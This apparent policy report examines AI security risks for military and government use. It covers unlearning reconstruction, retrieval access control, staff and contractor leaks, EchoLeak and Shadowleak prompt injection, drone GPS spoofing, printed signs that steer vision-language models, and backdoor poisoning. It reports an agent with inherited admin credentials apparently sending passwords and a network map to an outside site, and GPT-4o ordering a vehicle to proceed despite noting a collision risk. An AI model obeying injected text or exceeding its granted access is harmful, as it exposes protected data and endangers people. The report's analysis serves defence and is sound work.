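If a secret file gets into a training set by mistake, developers can try to remove its influence through machine unlearning, which updates the model to behave as if it had never trained on the file. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran et al., 2024) shows that an attacker who compares the model before and after this update can reconstruct the deleted data with high accuracy, sometimes completely.

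An attacker who compares a model from before and after a record was deleted can sometimes work out what the record said, as a simple average shows. Suppose ten officers earn an average of $50,000, and after one officer's record is deleted the other nine average $48,000. The ten salaries total $500,000 and the nine total $432,000, so the deleted salary was $68,000, which neither average reveals alone. A model's weights summarise the data in a more complicated way, but in a simple statistical model an attacker can use the change in the weights to infer the deleted record in much the same way. Retraining from scratch without the record doesn't help if the attacker still has the earlier version.

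An agency can reduce the risk by controlling old copies, since the attacker needs both versions, and by removing many records at once. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) cites this result to argue that no reliable method prevents large commercial models from exposing personal data. That claim is broader than the experiment supports, because the arithmetic is cleanest for simple models and much harder to apply to a model with billions of weights. Still, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* summarises research that found extraction is easier with access to several versions of a language model. An agency shouldn't assume that it can train a model on secrets now and remove them safely later.

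### Training on secrets or looking them up

Retrieval lets a model use secret material without training on it. The software divides documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, much as a face-recognition model does with a face. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the stored passages with the most similar numbers, and gives both the question and the passages to the model. The model uses the passages to write an answer, but its weights don't change. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reports that secure versions of this software often delete the question and answer when the session ends.

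Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares documents for such systems, gave German the example of an Iraq analyst who has no work reason to read reports on Chinese military technology from secret sources. Suppose that analyst and a China analyst work in the same agency. Both have Top Secret clearance and use the same network, and one of the China reports names an engineer who passes information to the agency.

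If the agency fine-tunes a model on everyone's reports, the Iraq analyst can ask who supplies information on Chinese missiles and may get the engineer's name. The analyst hasn't opened a file, so the document log shows nothing unusual. The agency can't close off the China material within the model, because training spreads it through the same weights that produce every other answer. It could train a separate model for each combination of permissions, but ten restricted subjects could require up to 1,023 models.

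With retrieval, the name stays in the China report until a search finds it. That protects the engineer only if the software checks who is asking. If the software searches with its own account, which can read everything, the Iraq analyst gets the same name. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that defences against memorisation don't help here. Filtering the search by each user's clearance protects the name if the documents are labelled correctly.

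Both mistakes breach need-to-know without anything leaving the secure network. An administrator can correct the retrieval system in minutes by changing a permission or deleting a document, whereas a model that has trained on the report needs retraining or unlearning. Retrieval is therefore the better choice for facts that must stay within a small group. The store still needs its own protection, because attackers can recover sensitive information from the lists of numbers as well as from the documents. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains this risk.

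Retrieval can't replace training for every purpose. A search returns a handful of passages, so it may miss a pattern spread across thousands of reports. A recognition model also has to train on pictures of a new missile launcher before it can find one in drone footage, and if the only pictures are classified, the training set is classified too. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the general problem to German as "a Catch-22", because a model needs more information to do its job than it can safely hold.

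The Pentagon plans to train language models on classified data, according to an MIT Technology Review report that cites an American defence official. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* and Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* both draw on that report, so neither independently confirms it. Companies such as OpenAI and xAI would train military versions of their models in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials intend to test the models on unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite images.

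Language models were already answering questions about classified documents when the plan became public. The plan was to also train models on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, which would put that information into their weights. Accredited data centres would make it harder for outsiders to steal the data or the trained model, but they wouldn't stop the Iraq analyst from learning the engineer's name. None of these accounts explains how the Pentagon would divide the trained models by need-to-know. Training them only on material that every user may see would mostly solve this problem, but it would also remove some of the benefit.

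### Should military AI be separate from commercial AI?

*Mind the Gap* argues that commercial models are a security risk even before an army gives them any secrets. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Whittaker works at Signal, an encrypted messaging service. They object that American policy on dangerous AI concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and set reporting rules for models that need very large amounts of computing power to train, but paid too little attention to surveillance and targeting, where armies already use AI.

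They point out that the training sets of commercial models contain personal data that companies scraped from the web or bought from data brokers. An adversary could extract this data from a model and use it to find and follow people, or use the model to draw conclusions about a population. They think restricting the sale of personal data wouldn't be enough if companies could still sell models trained on it.

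Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that a commercial model gives attackers more ways into a military system. An attacker can plant misleading pages on the web before a company collects them for training, or influence the contractors who rate a model's answers. The army that later buys the model can't trace where all its data came from or who worked on it, although armies normally require such records for equipment that can kill. They propose removing personal data from training sets, requiring traceability, and assessing whether armies could build their own models without starting from commercial ones. They conclude that it "may be necessary" to insulate military AI from commercial models.

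The personal-data argument is also incomplete, because language models probably help surveillance more by reading and connecting records than by storing them. Extraction works best on text that appears many times in the training data, and a private person's address usually doesn't. An intelligence service can get more accurate addresses by buying them from a broker or stealing a database than by extracting them from a language model. In one of the paper's examples, people photographed strangers, used a face-search service to find web pages about them, and had a language model work out their names and jobs from those pages. Removing personal data from the model's training set wouldn't have prevented this, because the personal details came from the pages.

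The argument about attack routes is stronger, and later work supports it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes research in which an attacker tampered with a model before someone else fine-tuned it on private data. The attacker could then recover the data by querying the finished model. A foreign intelligence service that tampered with a commercial model could, in principle, recover classified reports that an army later trained it on.

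But the attacker would still have to reach the finished model. Anyone with an internet connection could send thousands of prompts to the models in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment. Only people with accounts on SIPRNet or JWICS can query a model there, so extraction would require a disloyal insider, a stolen login or a stolen copy of the weights. Monitoring would probably catch someone who sent 5,000 garbled prompts, though not someone who asked one ordinary question. Restricted access greatly reduces the number of possible attackers, though it does little to stop an analyst who already has an account. *Mind the Gap* gives this reduction too little weight when it moves from attacks on public models to military ones.

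A military-only model wouldn't solve that problem either. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that it would still be open to extraction by anyone who could observe its outputs, and would still make mistakes. The main benefit would be knowing where the training data came from and who had handled it, which would make tampering harder. That is useful for software that helps choose targets, but it is a narrower benefit than the word "insulate" suggests.

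*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon instead runs commercial models on both classified and unclassified systems. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said the mistake had been to rely on a single model, because the leading company may change from month to month. His argument also counts against the military building its own model, which could fall behind within a year. Buying from several companies protects the Pentagon if one supplier falls behind or withdraws, but each additional model adds training data that the Pentagon can't fully trace.

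## How do staff, contractors and AI agents let data out?

The simplest way for a government document to reach an outside AI company is for an employee to paste it into a public chatbot. The employee is an authorised user sending the text to a company that isn't authorised to hold it, so the leak requires no server break-in or extraction from a model. An AI agent with a login can do the same without its user noticing.

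### Pasting documents into a chatbot

In the summer of 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, Politico reported in January 2026. CISA defends American government networks against hackers. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), had blocked ChatGPT for its employees, and Gottumukkala requested special access soon after he joined in May, according to Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*. None of the documents were classified, but some were marked "for official use only", a label meant to keep sensitive information from the public, as TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* explains.

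The uploads set off several automated alerts, and DHS reviewed whether they had exposed government information. The department later confirmed that Gottumukkala had temporary permission to use ChatGPT, according to *CISA Acting Director’s ChatGPT Uploads Again Draw Internal Anonymous Claims* (Pandagle, 2026). But that permission didn't necessarily cover uploading restricted documents. In a letter to Gottumukkala, Senator Charles Grassley (2026) asked what the "short-term and limited" access had covered, which documents Gottumukkala had uploaded, and whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing them.

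The harm was probably small in this case, since the documents concerned contracts and held no classified material. Text pasted into a public chatbot generally goes to the provider's servers, and the provider sets how long it stays there. Someone who takes over the user's account or breaks into the provider's systems may be able to read old conversations. The provider may also train later models on the text if the account's settings allow it. That is probably the smaller danger, because a model is unlikely to memorise a contract that appears only once in its training data.

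The alerts let DHS detect the uploads but not recover the documents. The block on ChatGPT didn't prevent the uploads because the agency had exempted its most senior official. An approved alternative gives staff less reason to seek an exception. Pentagon staff, for example, can use ChatGPT through GenAI.mil.

### A contractor's agent on a Pentagon network

In a much more serious allegation, WIRED reported on 29 October 2026, citing unnamed sources, that a contractor from the consulting company Accenture had connected a Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Constantin (2026) notes in *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* that her outlet had not verified the report. Other news accounts also draw on WIRED, so they do not independently confirm the allegation.

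According to WIRED's sources, several intelligence agencies used the system, which held controlled unclassified information and ran on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network. It was a production environment, meaning people used it for real work. The contractor gave the agent a username and password so it could write code and start cloud servers. Those credentials gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the controls in the normal login process. The agent then wrote code and saved it into the system on the contractor's behalf.

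The agent needed the internet for this work, and it appears to have sent the contractor's credentials, passwords and a map of NIPRNet to an outside website, which WIRED did not name. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already flagged the site as high-risk. A flaw in the site could let attackers feed instructions to a coding agent and steal credentials. The agent ran for two months before anyone identified it and fixed the vulnerability, according to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says*.

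Accenture says that an independent investigation found the allegations "to be without merit" and that it did everything the law and its contracts required. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, the company did not say who had investigated, or whether it was denying the connection and the data transfer. Its statement could therefore mean that none of this happened, or that something happened but broke no rule. The Pentagon declined to comment on the status of its networks. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* calls the leak of credentials "confirmed", which goes further than the evidence, since other accounts of the same report say only that it appears to have happened.

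There is no public evidence that attackers exploited the website's flaw in this case or entered a classified system. One source said it was unclear whether the website had kept the information, according to 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a Chinese summary of the WIRED report. The lack of a known break-in is only mildly reassuring, because an intruder who used the contractor's password would look like the contractor in the logs. New passwords would lock that intruder out, but the network map would remain useful until the Pentagon rearranged the network.

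Matt Triner, founder of the IT consultancy Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that such a map could help an attacker find the important machines and see how they connect. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, warned that combining unclassified information is a danger here too. For example, the location of a dangerous material and the weak points of the building that stores it may each be unclassified, but together they would be useful to a saboteur.

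Williams also worried about the code. Developers often test tools on NIPRNet before moving them to SIPRNet or JWICS, the networks for secret and top-secret material. A malicious program could behave normally during the tests and differently once staff had carried it across the air gap. Automated scans look for programming flaws and may miss a deliberate backdoor. To plant one, an attacker would have had to use the leaked credentials to alter the code, or influence the agent while it wrote the code, and nobody has shown that either happened.

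WIRED's sources say Accenture staff did not treat the discovery as urgent and that the company did not initially report it to the government. Contractors must report qualifying incidents within 72 hours, but it is not publicly known whether the rule applied here. Triner pointed out that contractors can fear losing work if they disclose a breach. Accenture holds more than $3.5 billion in federal contracts, including nearly $605 million with the Pentagon. That incentive is a reason to want independent checks on contractors, but not evidence that Accenture hid anything.

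The Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain in March 2026, and it is unclear whether the agent's two months fell before or after that decision. A ban on a supplier can stop official purchases, but staff can still open personal accounts. Anthropic referred WIRED to its usage policy, which forbids users from bypassing security controls without permission. The policy does little to stop someone who ignores it or doesn't realise it applies.

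### Why agents raise the risk

An AI agent opens files as it works, so its user may not know what it has read or sent, whereas a person who pastes a document into a chatbot chooses that document. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega* describes inherited privileges as the main problem. If an agent has all its user's access rights, a misreading or a malicious instruction from the web can lead directly to an action on the system.

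Suppose a contractor asks an AI agent to repair one script. The agent needs the folder that holds the script, but with the contractor's administrative login it can also read stored passwords, create servers and change other people's accounts. The contractor would rarely use most of these powers, and would probably hesitate before sending a password file to an unfamiliar website. An agent may send the file because the next step of the task seems to require it. In either case, the logs would record the contractor's name. A separate account for the agent, with only the rights the task requires, would limit the damage and make it clear from the logs which of them acted.

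Agents also need outside connections. The model behind Claude Code normally runs on remote servers, so the tool has to send the code and files it is working on to those servers. If WIRED's account is right, some material from the Pentagon system probably left the network even if the high-risk website received nothing. Coding agents may also download software packages, look up documentation and call other online services. Any of these connections can carry data out, and many can also bring in unwanted instructions.

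An AI agent's speed makes it harder to supervise. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 lines of code a day and a reviewer can check 500 of them carefully. After 40 working days, 60,000 lines would still be waiting. Skimming them could miss a backdoor, which may take up only a few lines. Review is even less useful against a leak, because an agent can send a password in under a second, and a reviewer who reads the log that evening will find out too late.

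A careless contractor could have caused the leak WIRED describes by typing the same credentials into the same website. But an agent has more opportunities to leak data, because it may make hundreds of small transfers in a day, and no one looks at most of them. It isn't known whether agents leak more often than people doing the same work, and the answer probably depends heavily on how much access they have.

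### Instructions hidden in an email

An outsider can also make an agent leak data. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them. The attack works because the model receives the user's question, the developer's rules and any retrieved documents as one body of text. In a conventional database, a programmer can mark a customer's entry as data so that the software never runs it as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that ordinary language allows no equally strict check, since almost any sentence might act as an instruction. Filters and training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in a document, but they can't guarantee that it won't.

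An attacker can steal data this way only if a system combines private data, untrusted text and an outbound channel. For example, an army supply office might have an assistant that searches its files, reads its mail and can open web pages. A supplier sends an email with a hidden request for ammunition delivery dates. If the assistant follows the request by putting the dates into a web address and opening it, the website's owner learns them.

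The theft works only if the assistant can read the files, receive outside mail and contact the web. Without access to the files, it has no dates to send. If it reads only internal mail, the supplier can't reach it, and if it can't contact the web, the dates stay in the office. But the office probably bought the assistant to answer outside mail using internal files, so removing these features would take away much of the benefit.

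Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's emails and documents. An outsider only had to send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could retrieve that email along with internal files, follow the instructions and send confidential details to the outsider's server, without the employee clicking on anything. The researchers got past Microsoft's filter for such instructions and its restrictions on outside links.

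Filtering searches by each user's clearance, which protects need-to-know in a retrieval system, would not have prevented this leak. Copilot searched only files that the employee was allowed to read, so every permission check worked correctly. The leak happened afterwards, when Copilot combined those files with an outsider's text and had a way to send out the result.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, a month before the public learned of it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production AI system, although Aim Security's researchers were demonstrating the attack. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that customers were unaffected, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft rated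 the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the American government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both ratings assume an attacker with no account and no help from the user.

EchoLeak is strong evidence that prompt injection can defeat the safeguards on a widely used commercial product, but much weaker evidence about how often real attackers succeed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes Shadowleak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The stolen data left from the agent's servers, not the user's computer, so an employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. If the alerts at DHS depend on traffic from staff computers, they would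 miss a leak like this.

The agent in the reported Accenture set-up also met all three conditions, since it held credentials, exchanged data with an outside website and had an internet connection. Attackers may have been able to use the website's flaw to request the credentials, but according to the sources, the agent may simply have sent them during its ordinary work.

An air-gapped network makes this kind of theft much harder, since an outsider can't easily email an assistant on SIPRNet or receive a web request from it. But analysts still bring in captured documents, foreign news and reports from allies, and any of these could contain a hidden instruction. The assistant might then copy a restricted fact into a widely read summary, which would be a leak inside the network even though the author of the instruction never saw the result.

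### The Army's battlefield network

Access limits and activity logs are the basic protections against careless staff and badly configured agents. In September 2025 a US Army official warned that the prototype of a new battlefield network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), lacked both protections. NGC2 links soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and its data layer is meant to share tactical information partly through AI services. The weapons company Anduril was building the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms under a $100 million contract.

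Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology officer responsible for authorising Anduril and Palantir's prototype battlefield communication system, wrote in a memo, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." He added that the Army couldn't verify the software's security either. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need, and no log tracked what they did. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report on the memo carried by BNN Bloomberg, adds that the platform hosted outside applications the Army had not assessed. One contained 25 high-severity flaws, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

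Chiulli judged that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary could gain lasting, undetectable access. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports that he also blamed a rush to add capabilities without proper oversight. The memo described weaknesses and did not report a theft, but without logs the Army would have struggled to find out whether a soldier, or a program using a soldier's account, had copied anything.

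Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said no one had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which doesn't answer the complaints about the other applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the Army had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks. He believed only one application still had vulnerabilities (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*).

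Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) reports that Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had switched on features its Lattice software already had but that "were not part of that initial prototype". This partly supports the memo, since it implies that those features were missing when Chiulli examined the system. It also makes a quick repair more believable, because turning on an existing access control takes less time than writing one. The Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, objected to the memo itself, saying "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business". Talking to the right people may well be faster than writing a memo, but it leaves auditors less to check.

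The dispute did not slow the programme much. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the network's common data layer (DefenseScoop, 2026). By August NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army officials told reporters that each application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it. *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (Axios, 2026) reports that during one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked for a compromise.

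That is an improvement on a system whose managers couldn't see what users were doing. But the evidence comes from the officials who run the programme, and one successful quarantine doesn't show how many intrusions the tools would miss. An Army evaluation of a test in early 2026 listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the subjects for later events, according to *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, so any remaining weakness would affect far more soldiers than used the prototype.

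Axios also reports that an earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly enter long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors change it so that soldiers log in once and other checks run in the background. People tend to get around security rules that keep them from doing their work, for instance by sharing a login or leaving a tablet unlocked. The contractor in WIRED's account may also have been getting around a rule to do their work, since they were reportedly trying to automate coding.

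### Leaks that need no AI

The cloud systems that support this technology carry some of the same risks. ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* reported in 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon computer systems for nearly a decade. American citizens with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", oversaw the work and entered the engineers' code into the Pentagon's networks. They were supposed to prevent spying and sabotage.

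Many escorts couldn't judge the commands they were entering. Some were former soldiers with little coding experience who earned barely more than the minimum wage. One told ProPublica that the escorts trusted the engineers' work not to be malicious, "but we really can't tell". The control was nominal because the cleared person between the engineers and the network didn't know enough to refuse a harmful command. A reviewer with thousands of unread lines from an AI agent is in much the same position, but lacks time rather than skill.

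Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts, but former officials said they had never heard of them, and a spokesperson for the Pentagon's IT agency couldn't find anyone who knew about the programme. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ended the use of Chinese nationals for this work and sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, according to CBN News' *Hegseth*. He also ordered an outside audit and a separate investigation into whether the engineers had put anything harmful in the code. ProPublica established that the engineers had an opportunity to spy, but not that they did so.

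A contractor can also expose data by neglecting routine maintenance. Reuters reported that the FBI removed a contractor on 5 October 2026 after someone failed to install a security patch, which exposed sensitive information about thousands of FBI employees. According to IBTimes UK, Reuters' sources said Accenture managed the affected platform, but the FBI did not publicly name the company. Nobody has established a link between this incident and the contractor in the Claude case.

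## Can an adversary deceive or take over an AI weapon?

An adversary can disrupt or mislead a drone much more easily than steer it. Researchers have forced a civilian drone downward with false navigation signals and changed an AI-controlled robot's commands with a printed sign. There seems to be no well-documented public case of an enemy taking over an AI weapon and choosing its target. An attacker could try this through the radio link, satellite navigation, the sensor image, the training data or the software supply chain, and each route requires different access.

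### The radio link and satellite navigation

A remotely piloted drone receives its orders by radio. An enemy can jam the link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, so the drone's receiver can't pick out the pilot's signal. Jamming stops the pilot from controlling the drone, but to steer it, the enemy would have to send orders that the drone accepts as genuine. Military links normally use encryption and authentication, so the enemy would need the secret keys, a flaw in the radio's software or access to the pilot's control station.

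Jamming is one reason armies want weapons that can finish an attack without a pilot. But jamming also blocks any order to break off the attack.

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The signals travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny timing error can cause a large position error. They are very faint when they reach the ground, and the format of the civilian signals is public, so an attacker can broadcast slightly stronger imitations, which is called *spoofing*. Once the receiver follows the imitations, the attacker can make it calculate a false position or speed.

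A University of Texas team demonstrated this on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, describe the target as an unmodified five-foot drone similar to those that police use. The drone was hovering about 60 feet up when a transmitter on a hilltop about 620 metres away sent signals indicating that it was rising. To hold its height, the autopilot made the drone descend. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from drifting out of control.

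The drone measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height from GPS. But its software combined several sensors, including the vertical speed from GPS, into one estimate of the drone's motion, so the false speed distorted the height. A second sensor may therefore give less protection than designers expect if a bad reading from the first can still affect the result.

The team gained only short-term control. Once the false signals had hidden the drone's true position from its autopilot, the attackers had to act as the pilot, which required knowing the drone's real position to within metres at every moment. Shepard and colleagues say that making a drone crash this way is not difficult, "but fine-grained control certainly is". According to a press account quoted by the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory, the device cost around $1,000, but its software took four years to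 develop. The researchers estimated in 2012 that more than 100 academics could build a similar device from scratch within a year, and that a cheap commercial signal simulator would be enough to confuse a drone. The equipment has probably become easier to obtain since then.

Iran claims to have done something harder by controlling where a US drone landed. In December 2011 it captured an RQ-170, a CIA-operated surveillance drone, with only minor damage to the undercarriage. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's link, which switched it to an autopilot that relied on GPS alone to return to its base in Afghanistan. The engineer said Iran then supplied false coordinates so that the drone landed in Iran.

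Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", because the drone should have been using encrypted military GPS signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. But they say that if the drone was programmed to fall back on civilian signals when it lost the military ones, Iran could have jammed the military signals and spoofed the civilian ones. Neither the CIA nor the Defense Department had explained the loss when the trade magazine Inside GNSS reported on the Texas test.

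Iran certainly captured the drone, but how it did so remains unproven. The Texas test showed that spoofing works against a drone that depends on civilian GPS, but also that a controlled landing, which Iran says it achieved, is much harder to bring about than a crash. An ordinary malfunction followed by a rough landing would also fit the damage.

Neither case required any AI on the drone. A newer drone might navigate by comparing its camera's view with a stored map, and GPS spoofing wouldn't affect that. Such a drone would depend more heavily on its camera and on the model that interprets the pictures.

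### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misreads it. Let x be an image, y its correct label and L a measure of the model's error. The attacker looks for the change δ that will

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The attacker makes the model's answer as wrong as possible while changing no pixel by more than ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 4, a person would probably see no difference between the original image and the altered one.

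A simplified model shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose software multiplies each of an image's 100,000 brightness values by a weight of either 0.02 or −0.02, adds the results, and reports a truck if the total is above zero. Randomly shifting each value up or down by 0.01 typically moves the total by about 0.06, because the effects mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every value with a positive weight and lower every value with a negative one. These shifts are just as small, but each one increases the total, which rises by 20. Real recognition models are more complicated but have a similar weakness.

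To find the right shifts, the attacker needs a copy of the model, a similar model to practise on, or many chances to submit pictures and see the results. The thieves who took the Flock camera got copies of the camera's models along with its footage.

In a digital test, the attacker edits the image after the camera has recorded it. An enemy facing a drone can usually change only the scene, by painting a vehicle or laying something on its roof, and has to guess where the camera will be. Rain, dust, shadows and motion blur can change the pixels by more than ε, the limit on the attacker's edits. *CHAI*, a study of attacks on AI-controlled vehicles by Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), notes that methods based on small modifications often fail in such conditions.

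Distance alone can stop a printed pattern from working. If a drone's image is 2,000 pixels wide and covers 100 metres of road, each pixel represents 5 centimetres, and a pattern one metre square fills 400 pixels. From ten times as far away with the same lens, the pattern fills only four pixels and loses almost all its detail. The attacker can make the pattern larger and bolder, but people will then notice it. A pattern made for an ordinary camera may also have no effect on a radar or a heat sensor, and many weapons carry one or the other.

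### Signs that give instructions

Engineers use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text, to help robots in situations that nobody planned for, such as choosing a roof for an emergency landing. The model's answer, such as "stop" or "left roof", goes to conventional software that moves the machine. The model also reads any writing in the picture and may follow it, much as an AI assistant may follow instructions hidden in an email. Writing works better from a distance and in bad light than a pattern of tiny changes does, because people design signs to be readable.

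In their physical test, Burbano and colleagues placed one robotic vehicle in front of another, so that the correct command was to stop. They printed a sign telling the robot to proceed and put it on or beside the vehicle in front. They varied the lighting and positions, and tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-source model InternVL. The table shows how often each model gave the dangerous command.

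| Situation | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| Sign on the obstacle | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Sign beside the obstacle | 92.5% | 42.1% |

The researchers evaluated photographs of the scene, so the percentages appear to count commands rather than actual collisions. In one case, GPT-4o noted that the vehicle could collide with something if it moved forward, but still gave the command to proceed on the grounds that the sign suggested it was safe.

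They also simulated a drone choosing between a clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, it always chose the clear roof. With a sign reading "Safe to land" on the debris-covered roof, it chose that roof in 92% of the runs.

In another of their tests, which is closer to targeting, a drone's software was searching for a Santa Cruz police car, and the researchers digitally added "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" to a picture of a black civilian sports car. The model identified the sports car as the police car. Armies have long used false markings to fool people, but a person would probably be suspicious of a sports car with police markings. If a weapon relied on such a model, an enemy might disguise an army truck as an ambulance, or get the weapon to attack the wrong vehicle.

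An improvised sign is less likely to work. In the landing test with GPT-4o, plain black-and-white signs succeeded 25.5% of the time, while signs with carefully chosen colours and other visual features succeeded 72.8% of the time. When the attacker can't predict the camera's view, signs designed for several images at once are more reliable than signs designed for one. Signs designed for a single image worked on 84% of those images but only 48% of new ones, while signs designed for several images worked on 73% of those images and 71% of new ones.

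The attacker had some advantages in these tests, because the researchers knew the robot's task and standing instructions and could practise on the model beforehand. They tested general-purpose models and did not use a weapon. GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer models aren't necessarily safer. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new images to its better reading ability, and current models read at least as well.

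A developer could have the software ignore all writing. Burbano and colleagues object that a robot on a public road needs to understand a road worker's sign. The objection is weaker for weapons, because a missile has much less need to take directions from strangers. But software that ignored all writing would also miss the word "ambulance" on a real ambulance.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can't get near the weapon may still be able to reach the data used to train its model. Data poisoning means planting material in that data to change how the model behaves. Some poisoning only makes the model less accurate. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

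For example, an enemy might slip several hundred doctored photographs into the training set of a vehicle detector. Each shows a tank with a certain symbol on its turret and carries the label "civilian truck". The detector could learn to recognise ordinary tanks and pass all its tests, yet mislabel any tank with that symbol. The testers would find the problem only if they happened to try the symbol. The enemy can also choose a symbol large and simple enough to see from far away, which avoids the main weakness of adversarial patterns.

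The best evidence on how much poisoned data an attacker needs comes from language models. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute ran what was then the largest experiment on poisoning a model's initial training (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor worked reliably in every size of model with 250 documents but didn't work with 100.

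Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of them, a share used in earlier work, would have taken roughly 155,000 documents of the length used here. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016%. An attacker who can plant a few hundred web pages therefore doesn't have to plant more each time a company enlarges its training set, at least up to the sizes tested. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the larger amount of clean text. Many commercial models are probably far larger than 13 billion parameters, and the experiment doesn't show whether 250 documents would be enough to poison them.

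The planted behaviour was limited to producing gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger phrase. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without training the model further. If an intelligence assistant did the same, its users would notice immediately and lose some working time. An enemy would gain much more from a model that quietly understated the number of tanks in a report, but the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model do this.

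Two smaller experiments tested other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. This experiment is probably the most relevant to armies, because it used fine-tuning and disabled a safeguard. Outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data, and an enemy could try to recruit one, but Souly and colleagues say the feasibility of such an attack is less well studied.

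None of this is evidence that anyone has put a backdoor in a military model. The numbers also come from text, so they don't show how many photographs would poison a vehicle detector. An army can control its own drone footage much more tightly than a company can control text from the public web, so the commercial language models that armies buy are probably easier to poison than the detectors they train themselves. The attacker would still have to get the trigger to the model at a useful moment, perhaps in a radio message that the enemy's analysts are likely to intercept and summarise with it.

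### Malicious updates

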